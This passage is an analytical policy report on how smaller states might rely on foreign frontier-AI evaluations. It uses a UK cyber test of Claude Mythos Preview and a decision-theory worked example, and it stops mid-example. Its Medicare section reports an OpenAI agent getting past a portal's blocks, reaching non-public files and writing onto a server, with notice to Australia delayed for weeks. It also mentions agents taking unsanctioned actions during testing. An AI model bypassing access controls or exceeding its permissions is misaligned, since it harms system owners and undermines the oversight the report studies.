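# Should smaller states rely on foreign AI evaluations or go without independent tests?

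## What is a smaller state choosing between?

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as *frontier models*, and people in nearly every country use them. Since late 2023 a few governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies that test these models or research how to test them, and some developers let some of the institutes examine a model before its public release. Most countries have neither a frontier developer on their territory nor a body able to test a frontier model before release. This report calls them smaller states. The term refers to capacity, so a country of 200 million people can be one. Their ministries, hospitals and banks will still use the models, and their governments must decide how much weight to give to foreign test results, chiefly those from Britain and the United States.

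### What a test takes and what it yields

A *frontier evaluation* is a test of what a frontier model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, especially where serious harm is possible. Institutes look at risks such as help with hacking and with chemical or biological weapons. Testers may ask the model expert questions about a pathogen and grade its answers. They may give it tools and see how far it breaks into a mock computer network. Or they may try to talk it past its refusals (red-teaming). A model can do badly at hacking and still be easy to talk into giving dangerous advice, so testers can infer little about one of these matters from a result on another.

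*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what this work requires: computing power, access to the model, test sets, scoring tools, and the funding and agreements that keep all of these available from year to year. It also requires staff who understand both the models and the danger being tested for, and few people know both language models and, for example, virology. With the most basic access, testers can send prompts and read replies. With deeper access, they can also examine the model's internal workings.

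Computing power matters because many current tests concern agents, models that act through software tools over many steps. UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that some frontier evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and that tests on a fixed budget can understate what the newest models can do. Some testing is still within reach of many governments. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine sets of tasks. But money alone does not secure *pre-release access*, a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it, and the developer can withdraw that permission.

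An institute that tests a model may publish a report, share its findings only in a private briefing for the developer, its own government or an ally, or release nothing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for openness about a test's purpose and method, but for withholding some details, including test questions on weapons and hacking and the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers and could let the questions leak into the training of later models. Withholding them is sensible, but it means that even a frank public report omits much of what a foreign specialist would need to check it. France's institute, in the same series, advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision a test will inform, and for whom. Evaluators seldom have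 a ministry in a third country in mind.

### Who tests now

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers, so their role is advisory. If the British institute finds that a model gives real help to someone building a weapon, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it cannot block the release. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which regulates the Union's AI market and treats evaluating general-purpose models as part of its job.

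The legal scholar Rachovitsa, in a November 2025 post titled *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, called the British institute the only well-resourced one. She also criticised its change of direction. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US government turned its counterpart into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In her reading, both now focus on security, meaning threats from hostile actors, and have turned away from unintended harms such as bias.

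The UK government's December 2025 release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Britain, the United States, Canada, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The network began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name at the San Diego meeting described in the release, when the UK also became its coordinator. India has an AI safety institute but is not a member.

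Private evaluators work alongside the governments. METR, an American non-profit, measures, among other things, how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. The Network wrote its first best-practice document for such private testers, NAAIMES (2026). NAAIMES (2026) anticipates that governments outside the Network will need their services too. Like the institutes, private evaluators need the developer's permission for early testing.

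### From reading a report to accepting a verdict

A smaller state can rely on foreign evaluations lightly or heavily. At the lightest, an official reads what the institutes publish, which takes a few afternoons and commits the government to nothing. A state on good terms with the British or American government may also receive briefings. These can include details missing from the public version, but the institute chooses what to share, and the state may be unable to cite it publicly when someone challenges a decision.

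The joint test, in which several institutes work on one evaluation, is closer still. The Network has published three: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025. A state can take part without running the tests itself. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Adan and colleagues, who reviewed the published records for every member, found no sign that Kenya ran a model itself. Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either. The records cannot show whether either country wanted this arrangement. Adan and colleagues report that the United States stayed out of the third exercise, while Rachovitsa reports that it missed the second as well.

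A government can learn about a model through reading, briefings or joint tests, but it must still decide how far the findings settle its own decisions. Even a state that has read only a public summary can rely on it heavily. Medicine has the best vocabulary for describing this reliance, because drug regulators have used one another's work for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a certificate scheme for medicines in international trade in 1969 and codified the wider practice in *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). IMDRF (2026), a text from the international forum of medical device regulators, still builds on that guidance.

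Under WHO's definition, *reliance* means that a regulator "takes into account and gives significant weight to" assessments by another regulator or trusted institution in reaching its own decision. The relying regulator remains independent, responsible and accountable for that decision. *Recognition* means accepting the other regulator's decision without further assessment, which usually requires binding legal provisions.

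When a European agency has approved a vaccine, a regulator elsewhere can use that approval through reliance or recognition. Under reliance, the regulator reads the European assessment, confirms that the vaccine offered locally is the same product, considers whether it will keep in the local climate, and then issues its own authorisation. Under recognition, it treats the European approval as sufficient. Regional systems differ in a similar way. The joint procedure that Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started produces recommendations that each member weighs for itself, whereas in the EU the regional decision can bind member states.

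Reliance carries over to AI without much trouble, at least as a concept. A ministry could take a British report on a model's hacking skills, check that the institute tested the version the ministry plans to buy, and give the findings weight in its own ruling. Recognition carries over badly because it requires a foreign decision to accept, and the British and American institutes issue findings, not approvals. A purchasing rule that admitted any model "tested by the UK institute" would look like recognition, but it would treat a test as a licence that the institute had not granted. Unless a state is prepared to adopt the rulings of the EU's AI Office, reliance is as far up the scale as it can sensibly go for now.

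### What remains without foreign results

A state with no national testing that also sets the institutes' results aside still has other sources of information. Developers publish their own reports, often called system cards and sometimes hundreds of pages long, on how a new model did in the company's tests. The state can also use whatever METR and other private evaluators publish, press coverage, and the work of academics and hobbyists who find faults after release. If a developer releases an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters are published, anyone in the country with enough computing power can test it.

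A smaller state that goes without foreign evaluations lacks a government's independent check. According to Rachovitsa, states created AI safety institutes because developers' own evaluations were not enough for proper oversight and they wanted credible ones from outside. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the institutes are free of the financial self-interest that leads people to doubt companies' safety work. Their independence has limits, since an institute that wants to see a model early must stay on good terms with its developer, and Araujo and colleagues report critics' concern that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Still, a public institute has its own staff and no shares to sell, so its evaluations are a different kind of evidence from the vendor's.

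A state also probably couldn't avoid foreign results entirely. Officials anywhere can read a British report published online, and developers quote institutes' findings in their system cards. A government can decide how much weight to give those findings and what else to pay for.

### The case for reliance and two objections

The case for reliance begins with scarcity, because few people can run these tests and developers give early access to few bodies. Roughly the same model goes on sale in every country, so a fiftieth test of whether it can help to design a pathogen would add little to the first good one. CSIS expects economies of scale when institutes share the work instead of duplicating one another's research. WHO (2021) takes this reasoning furthest, for medicines, arguing that regulators with few resources can be as effective as richer ones if they use others' work and keep their own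 staff for tasks that nobody else can do, such as watching for harm among local patients. Defenders of reliance can accept that the British tests are flawed, as long as the tests add something to the developer's own report and officials can allow for their known faults. An official who rejects the flawed tests must still make the decision, and will then rely largely on the developer's word.

The *false confidence* objection is that *borrowed assurance*, meaning confidence in a model's safety that rests on another state's tests, can leave a country worse off than ignorance would. It is reconstructed here from points that several authors make for other purposes. A test that finds no danger shows only that those testers found none with the time, budget and list of risks they had. UK AISI warns that restricted budgets can lead decision-makers to underestimate what agents are capable of. Caveats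 like that one tend to be dropped as a result is passed from the technical report to the summary, the minister's note and the sales brochure. In 2024 CSIS looked forward to companies telling customers that a model "has passed AISI testing", because this would build public trust. The objector fears that trust in a buyer who cannot see what the test left out. A ministry that knows it has no assurance buys slowly, writes strict contracts and keeps people checking the output. If it receives a reassuring result from London, it drops some of those precautions, even though the test may never have covered the risk it faces.

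*Crowding out*, the displacement of domestic spending, staff or skill because a foreign substitute is available, would do its damage more slowly. Adan and colleagues come nearest to making this objection in print. They argue that access without control over priorities and methods can reproduce dependency, and that collaboration should build independent capacity, not replace it. Their evidence, from twelve African projects and the three joint exercises, documents dependency but not a government cutting its own testing because foreign results were available, so that part of the argument is again a reconstruction. On this account, while British results are free, the finance ministry refuses every year to pay for testers, and the people who might have done the work emigrate or train for something else. Because judging a foreign report takes much the same skill as running a test, the state gradually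 loses its ability to tell good foreign evidence from bad, or to notice when the institute abroad changes its aims. Those aims are national. According to NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, the centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" as the Network's discussions go on. WHO foresaw a similar problem with medicines and wrote that governments should adopt reliance for efficiency and capacity, "not minimization of resources for regulatory functions". The objector doubts that a ministry short of money will follow that advice.

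## Which decisions in a smaller state depend on frontier test results?

A smaller state has no say in whether a foreign company trains a frontier model or puts it on sale. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software. Anthropic held it back from general release, as City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported, and chose who would get early access: the British AI Security Institute and technology companies including Google, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon. Even the American government mostly relies on requests. Early in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber defence. It requests that developers voluntarily let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). A ministry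 in Lima could make the same request, but it has little reason to expect developers to agree.

A smaller state can decide who buys a model within its borders, which systems the model may access, and how well to defend the country's networks against attackers who use the model. A foreign test result matters only if it could change one of these decisions.

### Rules on developers and rules on use

Some AI safety campaigners want countries outside the United States and China to use their markets, laws and diplomacy to change how the leading companies develop AI. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that this will not work. His main example is the EU's AI Act, the most ambitious attempt so far to bind foreign developers through domestic law. The EU has delayed its enforcement several times, and Leicht expects any developer that found a rule truly burdensome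 to enlist the US administration against it. He thinks treaties have even less chance, because no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Rules that bind foreign companies through market access also work best when mid-level officials settle them out of public view, and AI is now too prominent for that.

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks these governments should work on deployment instead, meaning how people and organisations use AI once it exists. He expects criminals to target rich populations whose governments have been slow to build defences. The US government can try to regulate the models if it worries about misuse, but a government without that option has to pay for protection.

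Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) checked this view against government documents in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Brazil, Kenya, India, Switzerland and the EU. They kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI, split them into provisions, and coded each provision by subject (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or serious-incident reporting), legal force and who bears the duty. Where a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. Language models helped to extract about four-fifths of the records, which a researcher then checked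 against the original text.

Of the 382 provisions they found, 22 percent are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, usually by the company or agency whose system is being assessed.

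According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The body of the paper, however, counts Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law as such a duty, alongside Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. On either count, the rest of the sample has no such duty except where EU law applies directly, as in France and Germany.

The study is a draft, leaves out defence and national security, and records what the texts require, not what officials do with them. This last limit matters in Japan, where an expert told the team that companies take a ministry's non-binding guidance to mean "obey". The sample also includes Britain, Japan and Canada, which have AI institutes, so the smaller states this report covers quite possibly have less law than the study found.

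Schwab and colleagues reply to Leicht that these states have already made the move he recommends. Most of what the states have enacted concerns procurement, public administration, online platforms and banks. Schwab and colleagues see this as deliberate, not as a failed attempt to regulate developers. They add that states can close some gaps alone, before any treaty. For instance, a government with an AI institute could rewrite the institute's mandate to let it act on its findings.

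This answer is partial because a survey of existing rules cannot settle whether rules on developers would work if more countries adopted them. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with such rules, but none has passed. Leicht has also become more ambitious for middle powers. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) urged them to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. By June 2026, in the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he wanted them to band together and build frontier models themselves, though his interviewer, Reed, reports that he thinks it probably won't happen.

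Both sides agree that, for now, a smaller state mostly governs how AI is used. But a health ministry can't sensibly decide whether an AI agent may handle hospital records without some idea of what the agent can do and how it behaves. The law gives the state few ways to learn this. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions in the study require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority. So outside the EU, what a government learns about a foreign model's tests depends largely on what the developer or a foreign institute chooses to release.

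### From patching to treaty talks

Cyber defence decisions depend most directly on foreign test results. When a flaw is found in common software, officials must decide how fast hospitals, utilities and ministries have to install the fix. An AI model that can turn the flaw into a working attack shortens the time they have. The attacker may be anywhere, so the results of a good test in London mostly apply in other countries too.

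Bank supervisors can act almost as fast, because they already have power over the banks. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 guidance note from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates that calls for qualified external specialists to review the cybersecurity of outside AI suppliers every year. Legally, the note is only advice, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Such a supervisor needs a rough idea of what attackers can now do, and it needs tests of its own banks' defences, which no foreign institute is going to run.

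Procurement depends more on local evidence. A ministry buying a system to answer tax questions needs to know whether it gets the country's tax law right, handles the languages people write in and keeps their data private. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, as the study describes it, uses check sheets for suppliers, a verification step before release, and another check after any major model update. Foreign results can help narrow the choice, for example by showing which models' safeguards are easy to bypass with prompts.

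A government that bars a chatbot from official phones is often worried about where the data goes or who owns the company. It might impose a ban after evidence that the chatbot had leaked official data. Most frontier evaluations measure other things, such as skill at hacking or virology, so their results would give it no reason to impose or lift a ban.

Foreign test results help the operator of a power grid or water supply judge whether attackers can use AI to break in. But whether the operator should let an AI agent run some of its equipment depends on how that agent behaves when it is connected to those machines with the permissions it would have. New South Wales requires its agencies to follow an assessment framework that covers whether a system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception. Any state could ask a supplier questions like these and then check the answers on a copy of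 the plant's software.

The case for leaving tests to others is strongest for rules on screening synthetic DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking that the customer is legitimate. The relevant AI test is a human uplift test, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. If such a test found that a model gives non-experts real help in evading these checks, that would be a reason to make screening compulsory or stricter. Few states have the specialists to run a human uplift test, and such tests are rare in law. Schwab and colleagues found them in only two documents, the EU's code of practice for developers and the British institute's account of its own methods.

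Emergency planners, who prepare for several hospitals or telephone networks failing at once, can learn more from the trend in test results than from a single score. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 the British institute estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded even that pace, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. A plan that officials revise every five years would be badly out of date under either estimate.

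Test results go out of date before a new law can pass, and few new laws depend on them anyway. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and South Korea uses a figure ten times higher as one of three conditions. None of the 127 prohibitions in the study takes effect at a defined level of capability. For legislators, a record of what has gone wrong at home is probably more useful than a foreign score, because it shows which existing duties failed to catch the harm. But in international talks, delegates will hear foreign results cited, and they need someone who can tell what those results support.

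The timings below are rough judgments.

| Decision | Result that would change it | How soon the state needs it | What serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patching and cyber defence | A model can attack ordinary networks with little human help | Days to weeks | Foreign result; incident report once an attack has begun |
| Bank supervision | Attackers can exploit flaws faster than banks fix them | Weeks | Foreign result, then local tests of the banks' defences |
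| Government procurement | The system fails at the ministry's own tasks, leaks data or drops its safeguards | Before signature and after each major update | Local test |
| Government bans | A tool has exposed official data or harmed users | Days after the event | Incident report |
| AI in critical infrastructure | The agent exceeds its permissions or does not stop on command | Before connection | Local test |
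| Screening of DNA orders | A model gives non-experts real help in getting past the checks | Months | Foreign result |
| Emergency planning | Successive models complete longer and harder attacks | Each yearly review | Foreign results over time |
| New laws | Harms keep occurring that existing duties miss | A year or more | Incident reports, with foreign results as background |
| Position in international talks | Institutes confirm or dispute one another's findings | Before the meeting | Foreign results, or a part in a joint test |

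### The British test of Claude Mythos Preview

The test of Mythos Preview is a good example of the first row, because a capable institute published its findings on a danger that crosses borders, and any government could read them. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

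These exercises test one skill at a time. A real intruder has to string dozens of steps together, so the institute also built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. The testers gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

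Performance was still rising when the budget ran out, so these numbers probably understate what the model could do with more money. They are also imprecise, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The institute acknowledged that it had told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network. It also acknowledged that the ranges lacked the active defenders and defensive tools that many real networks have, and that the tests were not penalising the model for actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had got it inside the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the technology that runs industrial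 plant. The institute cautioned that this failure was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range.

The caution was justified. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A water utility that had been reassured by the April failure would have had reason to reconsider about a month later.

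Some people thought the alarm was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, sets out their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview is exceptional, but a weaker reason for a government to relax. Two models with these skills are more of a problem than one, and the lack of a catastrophe in the first weeks is little evidence against slower or quieter attacks.

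### What governments did with the result

Britain responded within days. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber" and said the government had acted on the findings, though City AM's report doesn't give details. He also had to clarify that the range the model had completed simulated only a corporate network. City AM reported that officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre would discuss the model the following week, at a meeting chaired by Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank's risk chief. In Washington, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had already summoned the heads of several large banks. It isn't clear how much the institute's test prompted the British meeting and how much Anthropic's own announcement did. A finance ministry elsewhere could have called the same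 meeting on the basis of either.

A test result helps a bank decide how urgently to repair its systems, but the bank needs the model itself, or one about as good, to find the flaws in its own software before an attacker does. In April, anyone could read the British findings, but Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview. Epoch AI describes the company's accompanying programme as a $100 million-plus effort to secure the world's most critical software. A payments company may be critical to everyone in a smaller state and still not be on Anthropic's list. Lobbying for access to the model may help such a firm more than rereading the evaluation, though access to later Mythos models has also been limited.

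Chatham House described middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity after the leaps in AI models, and argued from earlier cyber crises that they are stronger when they act together. On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (2026), an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, warned in a joint call to action that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations within months, not years. They told leaders to cut unnecessary connections to the internet, patch faster, replace old systems, limit who can log in to critical ones, and rehearse for a breach.

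The call is urgent, but it names no model or developer and cites neither the institute nor any British test. Its signatories include three cyber agencies from outside Britain and the United States, whose own releases start from the joint text. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) presented its appeal to Canadian organisations, two days later, as following the Five Eyes statement, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* quotes from it at length. The agencies may well have seen the British findings, along with secret material, since the statement stresses how openly the partners share information about threats, but readers in countries outside the partnership cannot tell whether they did.

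New Zealand is the most instructive of the five. It isn't a member of the international network of AI institutes, so it is close to the kind of smaller state this report considers, but it belongs to a trusted partnership that gives it foreign knowledge already turned into advice. A country without such a partnership would have to work out the advice itself, which in this case was not hard. In April the British institute recommended security updates, access controls, sound configuration and proper logging, which is nearly the same as the Five Eyes list. The agencies themselves said, "These actions are not new, but are now urgent". A cyber agency could have given the same advice without knowing about Mythos, and many had been giving it for years. The test gave countries a reason to do the work sooner and to spend money on it this year. It could not identify which of a country's own networks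 were small, weakly defended and exposed, and officials cannot act on the result without that list.

### The Medicare portal

The second case, which involved no attacker, began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal blocked its access to certain information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent found a way round the blocks on 18 June and reached both public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* adds that the agent wrote files onto an internal server. OpenAI said that the agent had been working on an internal evaluation and that its models "took actions we did not intend".

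The damage appears slight. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage.

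The government's anger was mainly about the delay. OpenAI became aware of the breach in August, while reviewing its agents' activity, and told the Australian authorities on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. In the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026), Albanese also complains that the notice was an email sent only to a public mailbox. Services Australia, which runs the portal, then took until 15 September to report the breach to the national cyber security centre. Albanese told the public on 24 September, and the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) points to emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra as well.

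A capability score would not have helped Australia much here. A high score for hacking could have told officials that an agent might be able to get past a weak portal, but by that summer they could have known this from the Mythos results. The agent had no instruction to attack Medicare, so tests of how agents behave when something blocks them, which also exist, are more relevant. Schwab and colleagues note that in July the British institute and two developers published accounts of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute reported nineteen such events. But even a perfect test of this tendency would have given only a probability. Australia needed to know that an agent had entered this portal on this date and which files it had touched, and only OpenAI's records or Australia's own server logs could provide that. With prompt notice, investigators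 could have started in the summer and checked sooner whether the agent had entered anything else. Australia already has its own AI institute and belongs to the international network, but neither helped it find out sooner.

General advice would have helped more than a test score if it had come earlier and someone had followed it. Information Age describes the portal as a dated legacy system, and the government has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. The Five Eyes call, which Australia's own cyber security chief signed, came out four days after the breach and told leaders to deal with legacy systems because they are easy targets.

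The law would not have required OpenAI to write sooner. Schwab and colleagues found that no binding duty to report serious incidents is in force for AI model providers outside the EU, and that no jurisdiction in their sample has a binding duty to report near misses. A breach that exposed statistics and file names might not have counted as serious under their definition, which covers harms such as injury, major disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights. A government that wants to hear about the next breach would have to ask for notice of any unauthorised access, whatever the damage, and say who should receive it and by when. India's cyber agency already has a six-hour rule for reporting incidents, and its guidelines list AI-assisted attacks among the incidents covered. A purchasing contract could set a similar deadline for any developer that sells to the state, without a new law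 or any testers on staff. A staffed address at the national cyber agency would be a better place to send these notices than a public mailbox.

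## When is imperfect evidence better than none?

A foreign test that misses most dangerous models can still be worth having, depending on what an official would have done without it and whether the official knows how much it misses. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, measures a test's worth by its *value of information*, which is the expected loss of the best choice without the test minus the expected loss of the best choice with it. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

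### A regulator with a flawed test

A hypothetical regulator in a smaller state must decide how to respond to a new frontier model that is about to go on sale. It can spend $3 million on emergency defences, such as round-the-clock monitoring and forced software updates, or it can wait. If it waits, the country loses $8 million if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. Only the ratio of these amounts matters, and for simplicity the example assumes that the defences prevent the whole loss. Acting then always costs $3 million, while waiting costs, on average, $8 million times the probability that the model is dangerous. The regulator should therefore act if that probability is above 3/8, or 37.5 percent, and wait if it is below.

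The regulator's *prior*, its estimate before seeing any test, is a 30 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is less than 3, so without a test the regulator waits.

Now a foreign institute publishes the result of a test that flags 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 300 of them dangerous, the test would flag 240 dangerous models and 70 safe ones. Of these 310, 77 percent are dangerous, so the regulator should act on a flag. Of the 690 models with a clean result, only 60, about 9 percent, are dangerous, so otherwise it should wait. Its loss is 3 for each flagged model and 8 for each dangerous model the test misses, an average of 0.31 × 3 + 0.06 × 8 = 1.41. The average without the test is 2.4, so the test is worth 2.4 − 1.41 = 0.99.

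A lenient test catches only 40 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, 300 of them dangerous, it flags 120 dangerous models and 70 safe ones. Since 63 percent of the flagged models are dangerous, the regulator acts on a flag. Of the 810 models with clean results, 180 (22 percent) are dangerous, so the regulator waits after a clean result. The expected loss per model is 0.19 × 3 + 0.18 × 8 = 2.01, which is 0.39 lower than without the test, even though the test misses more dangerous models than it catches. Without the test, the regulator would wait on every model, so the 180 misses add no loss. Acting on the 120 dangerous models that the test catches reduces the loss on each from 8 to 3, a total reduction of 600. Acting on the 70 false alarms adds a loss of 3 each, or 210 in total.

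### Why free evidence cannot hurt a careful reader

According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched the argument in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published an early version in 1931.

The proof is short. The value of a test is:

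(smallest expected loss from one act chosen now) − (sum, over all results, of the probability of the result × the smallest expected loss once it is known)

Without the test, the regulator has to pick one action for every case. With it, the regulator can pick the best action for each result, which can't do worse on average because picking the same action every time is still an option. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a government that sets the best tax regime for each American state and so does at least as well, by its own measure, as one that applies a single regime to the whole country. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* adds that if every possible result leads to the same action, a free report gains the regulator nothing but does no harm.

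Good's theorem compares having a test with having none. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one test is better than another for everybody, whatever they have at stake. He used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which test A is more informative than test B if, in every decision problem, any expected loss achievable with B is also achievable with A. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that this holds whenever someone could imitate B by adding random noise to the results of A. He also proved the converse for cases with two possible states, such as dangerous and safe. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof of the converse, after Sherman and Stein had proved it for tests with a finite number of outcomes.

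The regulator's two tests are easy to compare. Discarding about 51 percent of the 80 percent test's flags and adding flags to about 6 percent of its clean results, both at random, produces the lenient test, which catches 40 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. So nobody who reads both tests correctly has a reason to prefer the lenient one. Enough noise turns any test into a coin toss, which is no better than no test. Blackwell uses this reasoning to reach Good's conclusion that a test read correctly is, on average, at least as good as no test.

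Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. Suppose that another institute has a more cautious test, which catches 95 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags half of the safe ones. Neither this test nor the 80 percent test can imitate the other. For the regulator above, with its 30 percent prior, the cautious test gives an expected loss of about 2.03, so the 80 percent test is better. But if an undefended attack would cause a loss of 50 instead of 8, the regulator would order defences without a test. The 80 percent test would then be useless to it, because even after a clean result, a 9 percent chance of losing 50 is worse than the loss of 3 from ordering defences. The cautious test would cut its expected loss from 3 to about 2.66, because a clean result leaves only a 4 percent chance of danger. A country with more to lose may therefore need a different test from the one that suits the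 institute's own government.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's result holds only under certain conditions. The evidence has to be free, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs along with money. Gathering it must not change the thing under test. In Skyrms's example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it works by lighting it. Whoever uses the evidence must also revise the probabilities correctly, choose the best act afterwards, and expect to do both.

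The theorem holds even if the test is poor and its reliability is not known exactly. In Ahmed and Salow's example, it applies to a bettor who thinks little of a horse-racing tipster, as long as he has some opinion of how often the tips are right. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to evidence that makes a claim more or less probable without settling it, as nearly every frontier evaluation does. The guarantee is only about averages, so a sound tip can still lose the bettor money in a particular race.

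Ahmed and Salow doubt that the theorem is as obvious as it looks. In their main counterexample, someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, he can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so he concludes that the number is probably even, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is, and loses. He loses in the same way wherever the hand points. He would have done better not to look, because he would then have declined the bet. The example depends on the disputed view that a person can receive perceptual evidence without knowing exactly what it is. An official can reread a printed report, so this is a small worry for governments.

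Their other counterexample is closer to how ministries think. Some decision theorists consider it rational to dislike gambles more strongly than the standard theory allows. A regulator with this attitude might like the certainty of paying 3 and fear that a clean result would tempt it into a gamble it would now refuse, so it could reasonably prefer not to see the result. The theorem can also fail for people who hold a range of probabilities instead of one number, as many officials probably do. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) attributes this finding to Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld. Good's proof therefore does not cover everyone, though neither exception shows that ignoring foreign tests is wise.

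### How a misread test does harm

Now suppose the regulator's prior is 50 percent. The average loss from waiting would be 0.5 × 8 = 4, so without a test the regulator orders the defences and loses 3.

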